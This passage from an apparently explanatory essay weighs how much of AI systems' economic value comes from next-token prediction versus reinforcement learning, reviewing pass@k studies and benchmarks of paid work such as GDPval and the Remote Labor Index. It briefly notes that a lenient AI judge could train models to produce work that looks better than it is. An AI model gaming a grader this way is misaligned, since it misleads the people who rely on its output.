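| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Guessing may have helped the base model slightly, since it gave 9.4 different final answers per 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the RL model. The two models combined reached 67.5% at 256 attempts, significantly more than the RL model alone, but their lead over the base model could be due to chance. The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution, but no simple rule could supply the few choices that decided whether it succeeded.

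### Evidence that training adds something new

Some experiments start with problems the base model never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks where no attempt passed every test, so ordinary RL had nothing to learn from. The researchers first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, then only for passing all of them. The model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks for about 450 training steps and then improved rapidly, until its pass@k was nearly 100 percentage points higher than at the start. This result is hard to describe as RL making an already common behaviour slightly more frequent.

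Longer training may also help. The 2025 ProRL experiments ran RL for unusually long. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others.

Cai and colleagues use a teacher to help a model with problems it rarely or never solves in 256 attempts. They fine-tune the model on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then apply RL. After three rounds, the average pass@256 of five models had risen by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the fine-tuning uses the next-token prediction loss, so some of the improvement comes from learning to predict the teacher's solutions rather than from the reward.

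Yue and colleagues found a similar effect with distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on text from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested. Prediction can therefore add abilities if the text contains the right reasoning. But that reasoning has to exist first, and here it came from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through RL.

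RL may be more likely to add abilities on tasks with several dependent steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and questions such as the nationality of a certain film's director. The model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. After RL, it solved 81 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts each, compared with 77 before. It solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. If RL had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

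The comparison with imitation is clearer. A copy fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same 200 training questions solved only 73. The RL model solved 72 of those and nine others. However, the researchers assembled the demonstrations from the dataset's annotations, so this is weak evidence about what a model could learn from records of skilled people at work.

Other studies look at how RL combines skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers linked maths problems so that solving one required the answer to the previous one. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL on linked pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL can combine skills only if earlier training has taught the model each of them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL raised accuracy on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 percentage points,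 from 13%, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

### When a small chance counts as an ability

The dispute depends partly on what it means for an ability to be "in" the base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answer. But a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so in principle it can produce any text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, and their argument relies on their base models having succeeded within a practical number of attempts.

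Improving each decision matters more when a task requires many of them. Suppose managing a client's order takes 20 consecutive decisions, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete about one order in a million, and 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate to 97% per decision, the model will complete 54% of orders. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but managing a whole order is, in practice, a new ability.

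This may be why base models catch up on school maths but not on questions that need several searches. It also explains why rewarding partial success can help so much, since a model that never completes all 20 decisions can still learn from completing five. How well pretraining has prepared the model for the task matters too, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* attributes much of the apparent conflict between studies to differences in this preparation.

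The evidence fits the view that next-token prediction supplies most of the separate steps and RL trains the model to choose and combine them reliably. RL could hardly supply the steps by itself. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward. These studies all used small models, probably with much smaller training budgets than the leading laboratories have, so they don't establish how much RL adds to a system like GPT-6 Astra.

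### Why reliability is worth money

Even if RL only draws out existing abilities, it may still create most of the economic value, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time is of little use unless someone can pick out the successes.

Suppose the account manager needs an hour to write a difficult quote and ten minutes to check a draft. A base model whose drafts are right 2% of the time will produce one good draft in 50 on average, so she'll spend more than eight hours checking. After RL raises the success rate to 60%, she'll spend about 17 minutes. If checking a draft takes c minutes and doing the work herself takes w, the model saves time only if

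p > c/w,

which here means a success rate above 17%. The ability to write the quote was there all along, but nobody would have paid for it.

If a program can check the work at almost no cost, repeated attempts by a base model become an alternative to reinforcement learning. With good enough tests, a programmer could let a model make 256 attempts at fixing a bug and keep one that passes. For most office work, no such program exists, and the customer can't be used to test many answers, since a manufacturer can't send a hospital 50 quotes to find out which one it will sign.

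Voting among a model's own answers can sometimes replace a separate check of whether they are correct. When Zhang and colleagues took the most frequent answer among 16 attempts on the AIME problems, the base model's score rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, not far below the 19.3% that the RL model scored on one attempt. With the same voting, the RL model reached 25.8%. Voting works here because a maths answer is a number that several attempts can share. It would not work for choosing among fifty drafts of a letter to a hospital, because every draft would be different.

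The sceptic can therefore accept that all of a system's abilities come from pretraining and still argue that prediction alone won't produce most of the value. A defender of prediction can reply that post-training is a fairly modest addition if it only makes existing abilities reliable. Such a system would count as a success for prediction on the loose reading of "alone", which allows light post-training.

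### How much information a reward contains

Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares how much a model can learn from each token it processes in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information. Some tokens are far more common than others, which reduces the figure to about 11 bits. A well-trained model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that each new token gives it about 3 bits.

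When RL grades attempts only as pass or fail, an entire attempt gives the model at most 1 bit of information on average. The average reaches 1 bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because more predictable results carry less information. At a success rate of 2%, the average is 0.14 bits.

| Training | Tokens per attempt | Most the model can learn per token |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, late in pretraining | – | about 3 bits |
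| RL on long maths problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| RL on tasks that take a person hours | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

These are differences of 30,000 and 3 million times. Ord summarizes the difference as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, because the ratio depends on the length of the task. Ten million pass-or-fail results contain at most 1.25 megabytes of information, while ten trillion tokens at 3 bits each contain nearly 4 terabytes.

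Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less. A graded reward could provide more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment has almost no value. Dwarkesh Patel suggests that learning little may be an advantage, because RL changes only what is necessary and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

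The calculation supports the view that RL mostly selects among abilities the model already has. Teaching a model to begin a response with "Alright" or to check a total takes very little information, and teaching it medicine takes far more. But the calculation doesn't rule out new abilities, because a model that learns little from each attempt can still learn a lot from enough of them, as AlphaZero did.

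Ord attributes RL's success to making models better at the tasks they are trained on, without improving them more broadly. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining on text, by contrast, improved models on thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out. Ord therefore expects fewer unplanned abilities as laboratories shift their effort from prediction to RL. If he is right, gains in programming will be a poor guide to how soon a model can manage a sales account.

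### Tasks a model can practise

Because a model learns so little from each attempt, RL requires a huge number of attempts. Patel argues that a task therefore has to be "grindable" as well as automatically checkable. By "grindable" he means that a laboratory can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point.

Patel's example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications. It's usually easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted, yet Patel describes progress as much slower than in programming. A laboratory can have a thousand copies of a model practise a programming task on identical copies of the software, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies going through its checkout. Other likely causes he mentions are that models see less good material on computer use in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes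 up about a million tokens of context.

| Task | Automatic check? | Many identical attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Yes, if the tests are good | Yes |
| Filling in a quote from a price sheet | Mostly | Yes |
| Ordering a part on a supplier's website | Yes | Only on a copy of the site |
| Writing a tactful apology to a buyer | No | Yes |
| Keeping a hospital's account for five years | Yes, but only after five years | No |

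A laboratory can avoid the website problem by building copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail. Such a copy is one kind of training environment, which combines a starting state, a task, the tools a model may use and a way to score the result. After each attempt, the software restores the starting state. For the supplier's website, engineers would have to copy the catalogue, shopping basket and payment page, invent orders for the model to place, and write a program that checks what the model bought.

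Building these environments is slow. Mechanize puts it at about a week of an engineer's time per environment. Patel expects it to speed up once models can write accurate copies of applications themselves, and thinks computer use may then improve quickly.

Software can't copy a hospital's purchasing department in the same way. A second model could play the buyer, but the first would learn what persuades that model, which may not be what persuades hospitals. A model can also judge results that no program can check, such as the apology. Toner points out that judging work is often easier than producing it. She can recognise a good logo, for example, without being able to design one. But the judge may not reward what a buyer would appreciate.

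### The bet on many environments

The laboratories don't need an environment for every job if practice in some jobs carries over to the rest. According to Patel, they are betting that enough practice will teach a model to make progress on an open problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. The model could then learn a new job from its context, much as an employee becomes useful over the first six months.

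There is some evidence that training on maths and code helps with other tasks. Toner notes that models trained mostly on these subjects learn to notice mistakes, backtrack, and break problems into smaller parts, which should be useful elsewhere. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites controlled experiments in which RL on maths preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did.

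Other results suggest narrower benefits. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the model could solve 84 out of 100 maths problems both before and after practising with a search tool. *OMEGA* found that practising two maths skills separately didn't always help with problems that combined them. Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained with short contexts may do worse with long ones. Patel asks why practising office tasks would prepare a model to build a business if practice on short tasks doesn't carry over even to longer ones.

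Toner expects something in between. She thinks laboratories will find ways to check results in some more fields, though these will cover only a small part of what people want from AI. She expects the training to then generalise enough that each further field needs only hundreds or thousands of chosen examples. She is unsure how broad a "field" would be. If it is as broad as "manage an online business", the bet will largely have succeeded. If a model needs separate training for booking a flight and for scheduling a meeting, laboratories will have to work through the economy almost task by task.

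How much credit next-token prediction deserves depends partly on how widely RL practice generalises. If it generalises widely, RL will have provided much of a system's ability to do unfamiliar work. If it doesn't, that ability will still come mostly from pretraining, and the sceptic expects systems to be weakest at such work.

### Rewarding the prediction itself

The line between prediction and RL isn't always clear. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, propose a method called reinforcement pre-training that turns ordinary text into RL tasks:

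1. The software takes a passage and stops before a token that is hard to predict, for example after "Electric force grows with charge".
2. The model writes out eight chains of reasoning about what might come next, each ending in a guess.
3. A guess earns a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded text, in this case "size", and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO makes the reasoning that led to correct guesses more probable.

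The objective is very close to next-token prediction. The average reward is the probability that the model outputs the right token, whereas ordinary training maximises the logarithm of that probability. The main difference is that the model can reason before it answers. Both methods need only recorded text, so a laboratory wouldn't have to build an environment or write an answer key.

Dong and colleagues used the method to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions. The model's accuracy in predicting the hardest tokens rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. Its score on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge in 285 fields, rose from 36.1% to 39.0%.

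For comparison, they continued ordinary next-token training on the same text. The model's score on a set of checkable problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, while reinforcement pre-training raised it to 56.3%. The text contained finished solutions, so ordinary training may well have lowered the score by pushing a model that had learned to reason at length towards writing short, polished answers. Text that included the working might not have had this effect.

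The method also takes a lot of compute. If the model writes eight chains of reasoning of 1,000 tokens each, it generates 8,000 tokens to learn from one token of text. Dong and colleagues therefore leave out tokens that are easy to predict.

Reinforcement pre-training uses a reward, so it isn't strictly prediction alone. But the sceptic's argument depends more on where the information comes from than on the form of the loss. The method can't teach a model a discount rule that nobody has recorded, though it may help the model learn more from existing records. It also hasn't been shown to teach a base model to reason, because Dong and colleagues began with a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

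## What would count as evidence, and what tests on paid work show

Most comparisons of base models with their RL-trained versions use maths problems and short programs, which nobody pays for. Evidence about economic value has to come from paid work, and from tests where sceptics and defenders of prediction expect different results. The best-known tests of paid work aimed instead to measure how good finished AI products are.

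### Four tests

| Test | What the sceptic expects | What a defender of prediction expects |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same paid tasks to a base model and its post-trained version | The base model fails at most of them, however good the prompt | With good prompts and the same software, the base model gets most of the way |
| Give a model the same task with and without the firm's background information | It does much worse without the information, and written notes don't bring it up to an experienced employee's level | It loses no more than a capable newcomer would, and notes make up most of the loss |
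| Compare progress across occupations by how much of the work leaves a record | Progress is fast only where performance records are plentiful | Progress is broad, because skills carry over |
| Train a system only by prediction, on records commissioned for one job | It copes with cases like the recorded ones and fails at new or long ones | It approaches the skill of the people in the records, even with new customers |

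Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct test, but it can underrate the base model, which may respond to a request for a quote by writing another request. Testers therefore have to put worked examples in its prompt and give it the same software as the post-trained version. They also have to fix the number of attempts, since the pass@k results show how much a base model's score depends on it. Recent web text complicates the comparison because it contains many chatbot answers, so a new base model has partly learned from the output of post-trained models.

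The test with and without background information needs people for comparison. Suppose the medical equipment manufacturer has 100 quotes to write and counts how many come out right:

| Who writes the quotes | Without the firm's notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 70 |
| Capable newcomer | 40 | 80 |
| Experienced account manager | 90 | 90 |

Removing the notes lowers the model's and the newcomer's scores by 40 quotes each, so that loss isn't specific to prediction. With the notes, the model is still 20 quotes behind the account manager and the newcomer is 10 behind, which suggests that about half of the model's shortfall comes from things the notes leave out. The result also depends on who writes the notes, because knowing what is relevant is a large part of the job. For example, a single page that mentions only the discount rule reveals that the discount matters.

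Comparing occupations by how much of their work leaves a record runs into a different difficulty. Programming leaves more records than almost any other work, but it is also unusually easy to check automatically, so laboratories have used reinforcement learning on it heavily. Fast progress in programming could come from either. To separate the two, researchers would have to look at work that has only one of these advantages:

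| | Automatic check | No automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Many records | Programming | Translation, standard contracts |
| Few records | Ordering parts on a supplier's website | Hearing a bluff on the phone |

Rapid progress would be evidence for prediction if it came in translation and contracts, and for reinforcement learning if it came in ordering parts. Researchers should compare how much scores improve rather than the scores themselves, because some occupations have harder tasks.

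A system trained only on commissioned records would come closest to the wide reading of "alone". The firm would have to start from a base model. It would also have to keep some customers and the most recent months out of the training data, because otherwise the model could do well by repeating old quotes. It couldn't train on only the best records, because selecting them would add a judgment of quality.

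None of the studies below fully compares a base model with its post-trained version on paid work. OpenAI has run part of the background test, and a large survey of workers allows a rough comparison across occupations. The model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot is the closest to a system trained only on records of a job, although its records were public rather than commissioned.

### Codex and the first Copilot

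Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, went on general sale in June 2022. It used a model from OpenAI's Codex family, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They took GPT-3-type models with up to 12 billion parameters and continued next-token training on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public GitHub projects, without rewards or human ratings.

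The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in HumanEval on a single attempt and 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts. GPT-3, which was trained mostly on ordinary text, solved almost none. Starting from GPT-3 instead of random weights made the Codex models learn faster but didn't improve their final performance. This supports Reed's view that records of people doing a task are worth far more than text about it.

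Codex also did worse as tasks became more complex. Chen and colleagues wrote problems that chained simple operations, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, so three more operations cut it to between an eighth and a twenty-seventh of its starting value. Codex also wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, much like the models that made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

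Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) measured how much time GitHub Copilot saves programmers in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 professional programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 55.8%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Several of the researchers also worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

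Even the low end of that range would be worth money. At $60 an hour, saving 90 minutes on one task is worth $90, more than the $10 a month that a subscription cost. A model that fails on most first attempts could be this useful because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion in seconds.

So the trial refutes the claim that next-token prediction yields no economic value, provided the product was trained by prediction alone. It probably was, but this isn't certain, because Copilot used a production version of Codex that differed from the published models. The trial doesn't test the claim about *most* value. GitHub holds thousands of simple web servers, the instructions were complete, and the programmers started from an almost empty project rather than a company's complicated existing code. The task was therefore familiar, documented and only slightly complex. A sceptic who accepts premise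 2 would expect prediction to help with such a task.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests much larger pieces of work. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them for clients on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set cost about $144,000.

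For each project, the AI system gets the client's brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.2% |
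| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, based on only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes in 218, and 15.8% to 38 in 240, so the 15.8% figure appears to come from the completed run. Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, also lists 15.80% on its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which has no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

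The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models improved, because the testing conditions improved too. According to Brand and Burnham, the original runs were limited to one hour and had little of the relevant software. By July, a system had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Fable 5 still scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, which had the same tools, and the larger budget probably does not explain the whole difference.

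The projects AI has completed so far have also been worth less than average. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these accounted for only $1,720 of the $144,000, or 1.2%. The share of money is the better measure for a claim about most economic value.

Grading the projects required human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and tuned it until its scores for older models matched the human ones. But it was far too lenient with newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in almost the right order.

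One bathroom design suggests why the judge went wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in design software and inspect it, which AI systems do badly. A laboratory that used such a judge to reward its models would risk training them to produce work that looks better than it is.

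The high rate of agreement between human evaluators is little evidence that they agree about which projects deserve to pass. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would still agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

Complexity may not explain the failures. In the 2025 runs, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Some of these failures happened because models lost track of a long task, but many happened because they couldn't see or hear what was wrong with a picture or recording. In the July results, success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models finished some coding that would take a person hours, yet failed to transcribe music, which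 a skilled musician does quickly.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test that includes the sales quote, concentrates on office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, and people in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year in the United States. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation compare unlabeled work from a model and a human expert, then choose the better one or call it a tie.

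In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied against experienced professionals on 47.6% of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. On this test, the best models do about as well as the professionals or better.

The savings from such work are smaller than you'd expect from the scores, because somebody has to check it. On the public tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. A draft saves time only if the model's success rate (p) is higher than the checking time (c) divided by the working time (w), which is 27% here. The table shows what happens if an expert tries the model once, then does the task personally unless the result is better than an expert's.

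| Model | Rated better than the expert's work | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but reviewing and redoing its work reduced the speed gain to 12%. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won outright on 60% of tasks. The same calculation then gives a gain of about 50%, if reviewing takes as long as before. These figures somewhat understate the gain, since work can be usable without being better than an expert's. But they leave out the damage serious mistakes can do. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and the experts called about 3% of the results catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

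More recent results don't continue this series. The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with one another rather than with people. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1861 for that model on a revised version, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a rating system from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. It doesn't show whether either model matches an expert. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that GPT-6 Astra needs 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5, but the number of turns doesn't measure the quality of the work.

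APEX-Agents, built by the data firm Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, the model has to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, and in another, it has to value the payments to shareholders if a company became a property trust. The average task takes an expert about two hours. An AI judge marks the model's answers against a list of required facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

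That score is hard to compare with GDPval's 74%. Mercor's experts used language models to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be less typical of what bankers and lawyers usually do. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the software held the models back, because it gave them 79 specialised tools to manage when they might have done better writing code directly. A low score on a deliberately difficult test doesn't show how much ordinary paid work a model can do.

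### The background comes with the task

In all three tests, as in the sales quote, the relevant information comes with the task, which limits what they can show about the sceptic's argument:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | What the project needs | What the task needs, or can be found on the web | What the task needs, among many irrelevant files |
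| Contact with a client or colleagues | None | None | None |
| Wider business context | None | None | None |

For the Remote Labor Index, the professional who had done the work supplied the brief and files, and reviewers checked that these were enough to complete the project. They removed projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. If the result depended on something only a person such as an account manager knew, that information had to be written into the prompt or the task was excluded.

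These tests exclude work that depends on undocumented rules because a stranger has to be able to grade it, and a grader can't fairly mark a model down for breaking a rule that neither has seen. Their scores therefore can't support or refute the sceptic's claim that prediction fails at undocumented tasks. They can measure whether a model carries out a long task with many parts when it has all the information.

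APEX-Agents goes slightly further, because the model has to find the relevant documents in a folder full of unrelated projects. In the manufacturer's case, the discount memo would be among 500 other files. This is a realistic difficulty, but the information is still in the folder. The test leaves out what nobody has written down, such as the buyer's tone on the phone or the fact that the scanner is unused.

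OpenAI ran one experiment that resembles the test with and without background information. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened an earlier set of GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts, and particularly struggled to work out the context.

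The experiment shows that part of GPT-5's success depended on careful instructions. The model still had the reference files, so it lost guidance rather than facts that only the firm knew. The experiment also didn't compare the model with people given the same short prompts. A capable newcomer might have struggled too, so the result doesn't show whether the model was weak or the request was just unclear.

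### Thousands of ordinary tasks

Another way to cover more of the economy is to test many more tasks, each of them smaller. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from the O*NET list and kept tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 of these tasks, up from just over 3,000 in March. The researchers turned each task into one or two concrete examples and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then scored the answers from 1 to 9.

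A score of 7 means that an answer meets the minimum requirements and a manager could use it unchanged. Across all models, 60% of answers reached that level. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On 90-minute tasks, the share of minimally sufficient answers from the best available models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the share to reach 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030, though they call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

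These success rates are far higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, even for models from the same period, mostly because the tests were different. The survey used only text and asked for answers of at most 700 words, which nobody compared with a finished professional product. Its prompts also contained all the necessary information, so, like the other tests, it excluded undocumented work. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that gathering this information may be difficult and costly in practice.

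The study is more useful on complexity. If errors accumulate over many dependent steps, success should fall steeply as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T)),

where P is the chance of a usable answer, T is the time a person needs, and β determines how quickly success falls. They found a β of −0.27. They also calculated β for the data behind METR's time horizons and got −1.08. Starting from a 60% success rate, a task ten times as long then has the following chance of success:

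| Data | Slope β | Success on a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET-based tasks | −0.27 | 53% |
| METR's research and software tasks | −1.08 | 34% |

The finding that length hardly matters in ordinary office work is weaker evidence against the argument from complexity than it seems, because few tasks that take a person 20 hours fit into a 700-word answer. The person may spend most of those hours reading documents or waiting for colleagues to supply information that the model is given in the prompt. In that case, human time is a poor measure of how many dependent steps the model has to take. Mertens and colleagues point out that most answers stayed well below the length limit, but those answers may still have left out things a real employer would want.

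The effect of task length also varies across the other tests. Success on GDPval declines steadily as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index it stays flat or rises slightly. Length seems to make tasks harder mainly when each step depends on the last, as in debugging a program.

The flat curve also makes task length a misleading measure of progress. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is even faster than in METR's figures. But on a nearly flat curve, a small rise in success corresponds to a very large increase in length. Over the same period, success on tasks of a fixed length rose by about 8–10 percentage points a year, which is still rapid progress but sounds much less dramatic.

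Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. But newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require additional training, perhaps reinforcement learning (RL), in how to combine short ones. This fits the view that pretraining teaches a model the separate steps and RL teaches it to combine them. The evidence is indirect, and it is weak because newer models also have better pretraining data and developers may give large models more post-training than small ones.

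The survey also allows a rough version of the comparison across occupations:

| Group of occupations | Usable answers | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Computing is among the least successful of the 22 groups even though programmers publish so much code, and repair workers, who publish very little of their work, come first. We wouldn't expect this ranking if the amount of recorded work determined success. However, the survey leaves out physical repair work, and the tasks that remain are probably among the best documented in the job. A technician's written maintenance schedule, for example, resembles thousands of others. Computing tasks are also longer and may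 be harder.

Changes over time are more informative than these levels. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved on older ones by broadly similar amounts across occupational groups, with a few exceptions. This counts somewhat against the view that progress happens only where performance records are plentiful. But the researchers didn't measure how much of each occupation's work leaves a record, and every prompt supplied the local information that such records would contain. The result therefore supports the claim that models have broadly improved at writing usable answers, which is a weaker claim than that they have broadly improved at doing the jobs.

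### Real tasks at one organisation

Epoch AI tested models on its own work to try to get closer to a whole job. The researchers chose tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools themselves. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

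The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Work that meets 65% of a list of requirements may still be unpublishable, just as the manufacturer can't send a sales quote with only seven correct lines out of ten, so the score isn't the share of tasks the models could do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested these newer versions and four other models. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

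This is better evidence about undocumented work than the three larger tests provide, because finding the background was part of the task. Models that can match experts on GDPval's well-specified tasks still fall short when they have to find out for themselves what the task requires, as one would expect from the sceptic's argument.

Eleven tasks at one organisation can't show how large the gap is elsewhere, though. Epoch also publishes much of its work, so models may have seen more of its methods and house style than of the manufacturer's. And a model can miss the standard because it lacks context, loses track of a long task or has poor taste in graphics. To find out which, Epoch could repeat the tasks with a full written briefing, and have a capable newcomer do them both with and without it.

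Freelance work is changing while researchers test models on it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. A fixed set of old projects like the Remote Labor Index can't measure these changes. If clients start asking for kinds of work that barely existed in 2025, a model could complete more and more of the old projects while the most valuable work shifts to kinds the index doesn't include.

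### Why the credit can't be divided

The score of a system such as Fable 5 can't be divided into separate contributions from pretraining and post-training, even though the system learned most of what it knows in pretraining. Suppose a base model succeeds at a task 2% of the time and its post-trained version succeeds 60% of the time. A network that went through the same post-training without any pretraining would almost certainly score zero. Removing post-training then lowers the score by 58 percentage points, and removing pretraining lowers it by 60. The two losses add up to 118 points, well over the 60 there were to lose, because each stage depends on the other. The only figure that measures prediction alone is the base model's 2%.

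The software around a model makes the problem worse. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work more carefully and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points with no further training. Fable 5 had an AI critic, 30 applications and up to a day for each project. A base model without any of these would do worse for reasons unrelated to its training.

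The same objection applies to every finished product, including GPT-6 Astra. Codex is the exception among the systems here, but it is far weaker than the models people now argue about.

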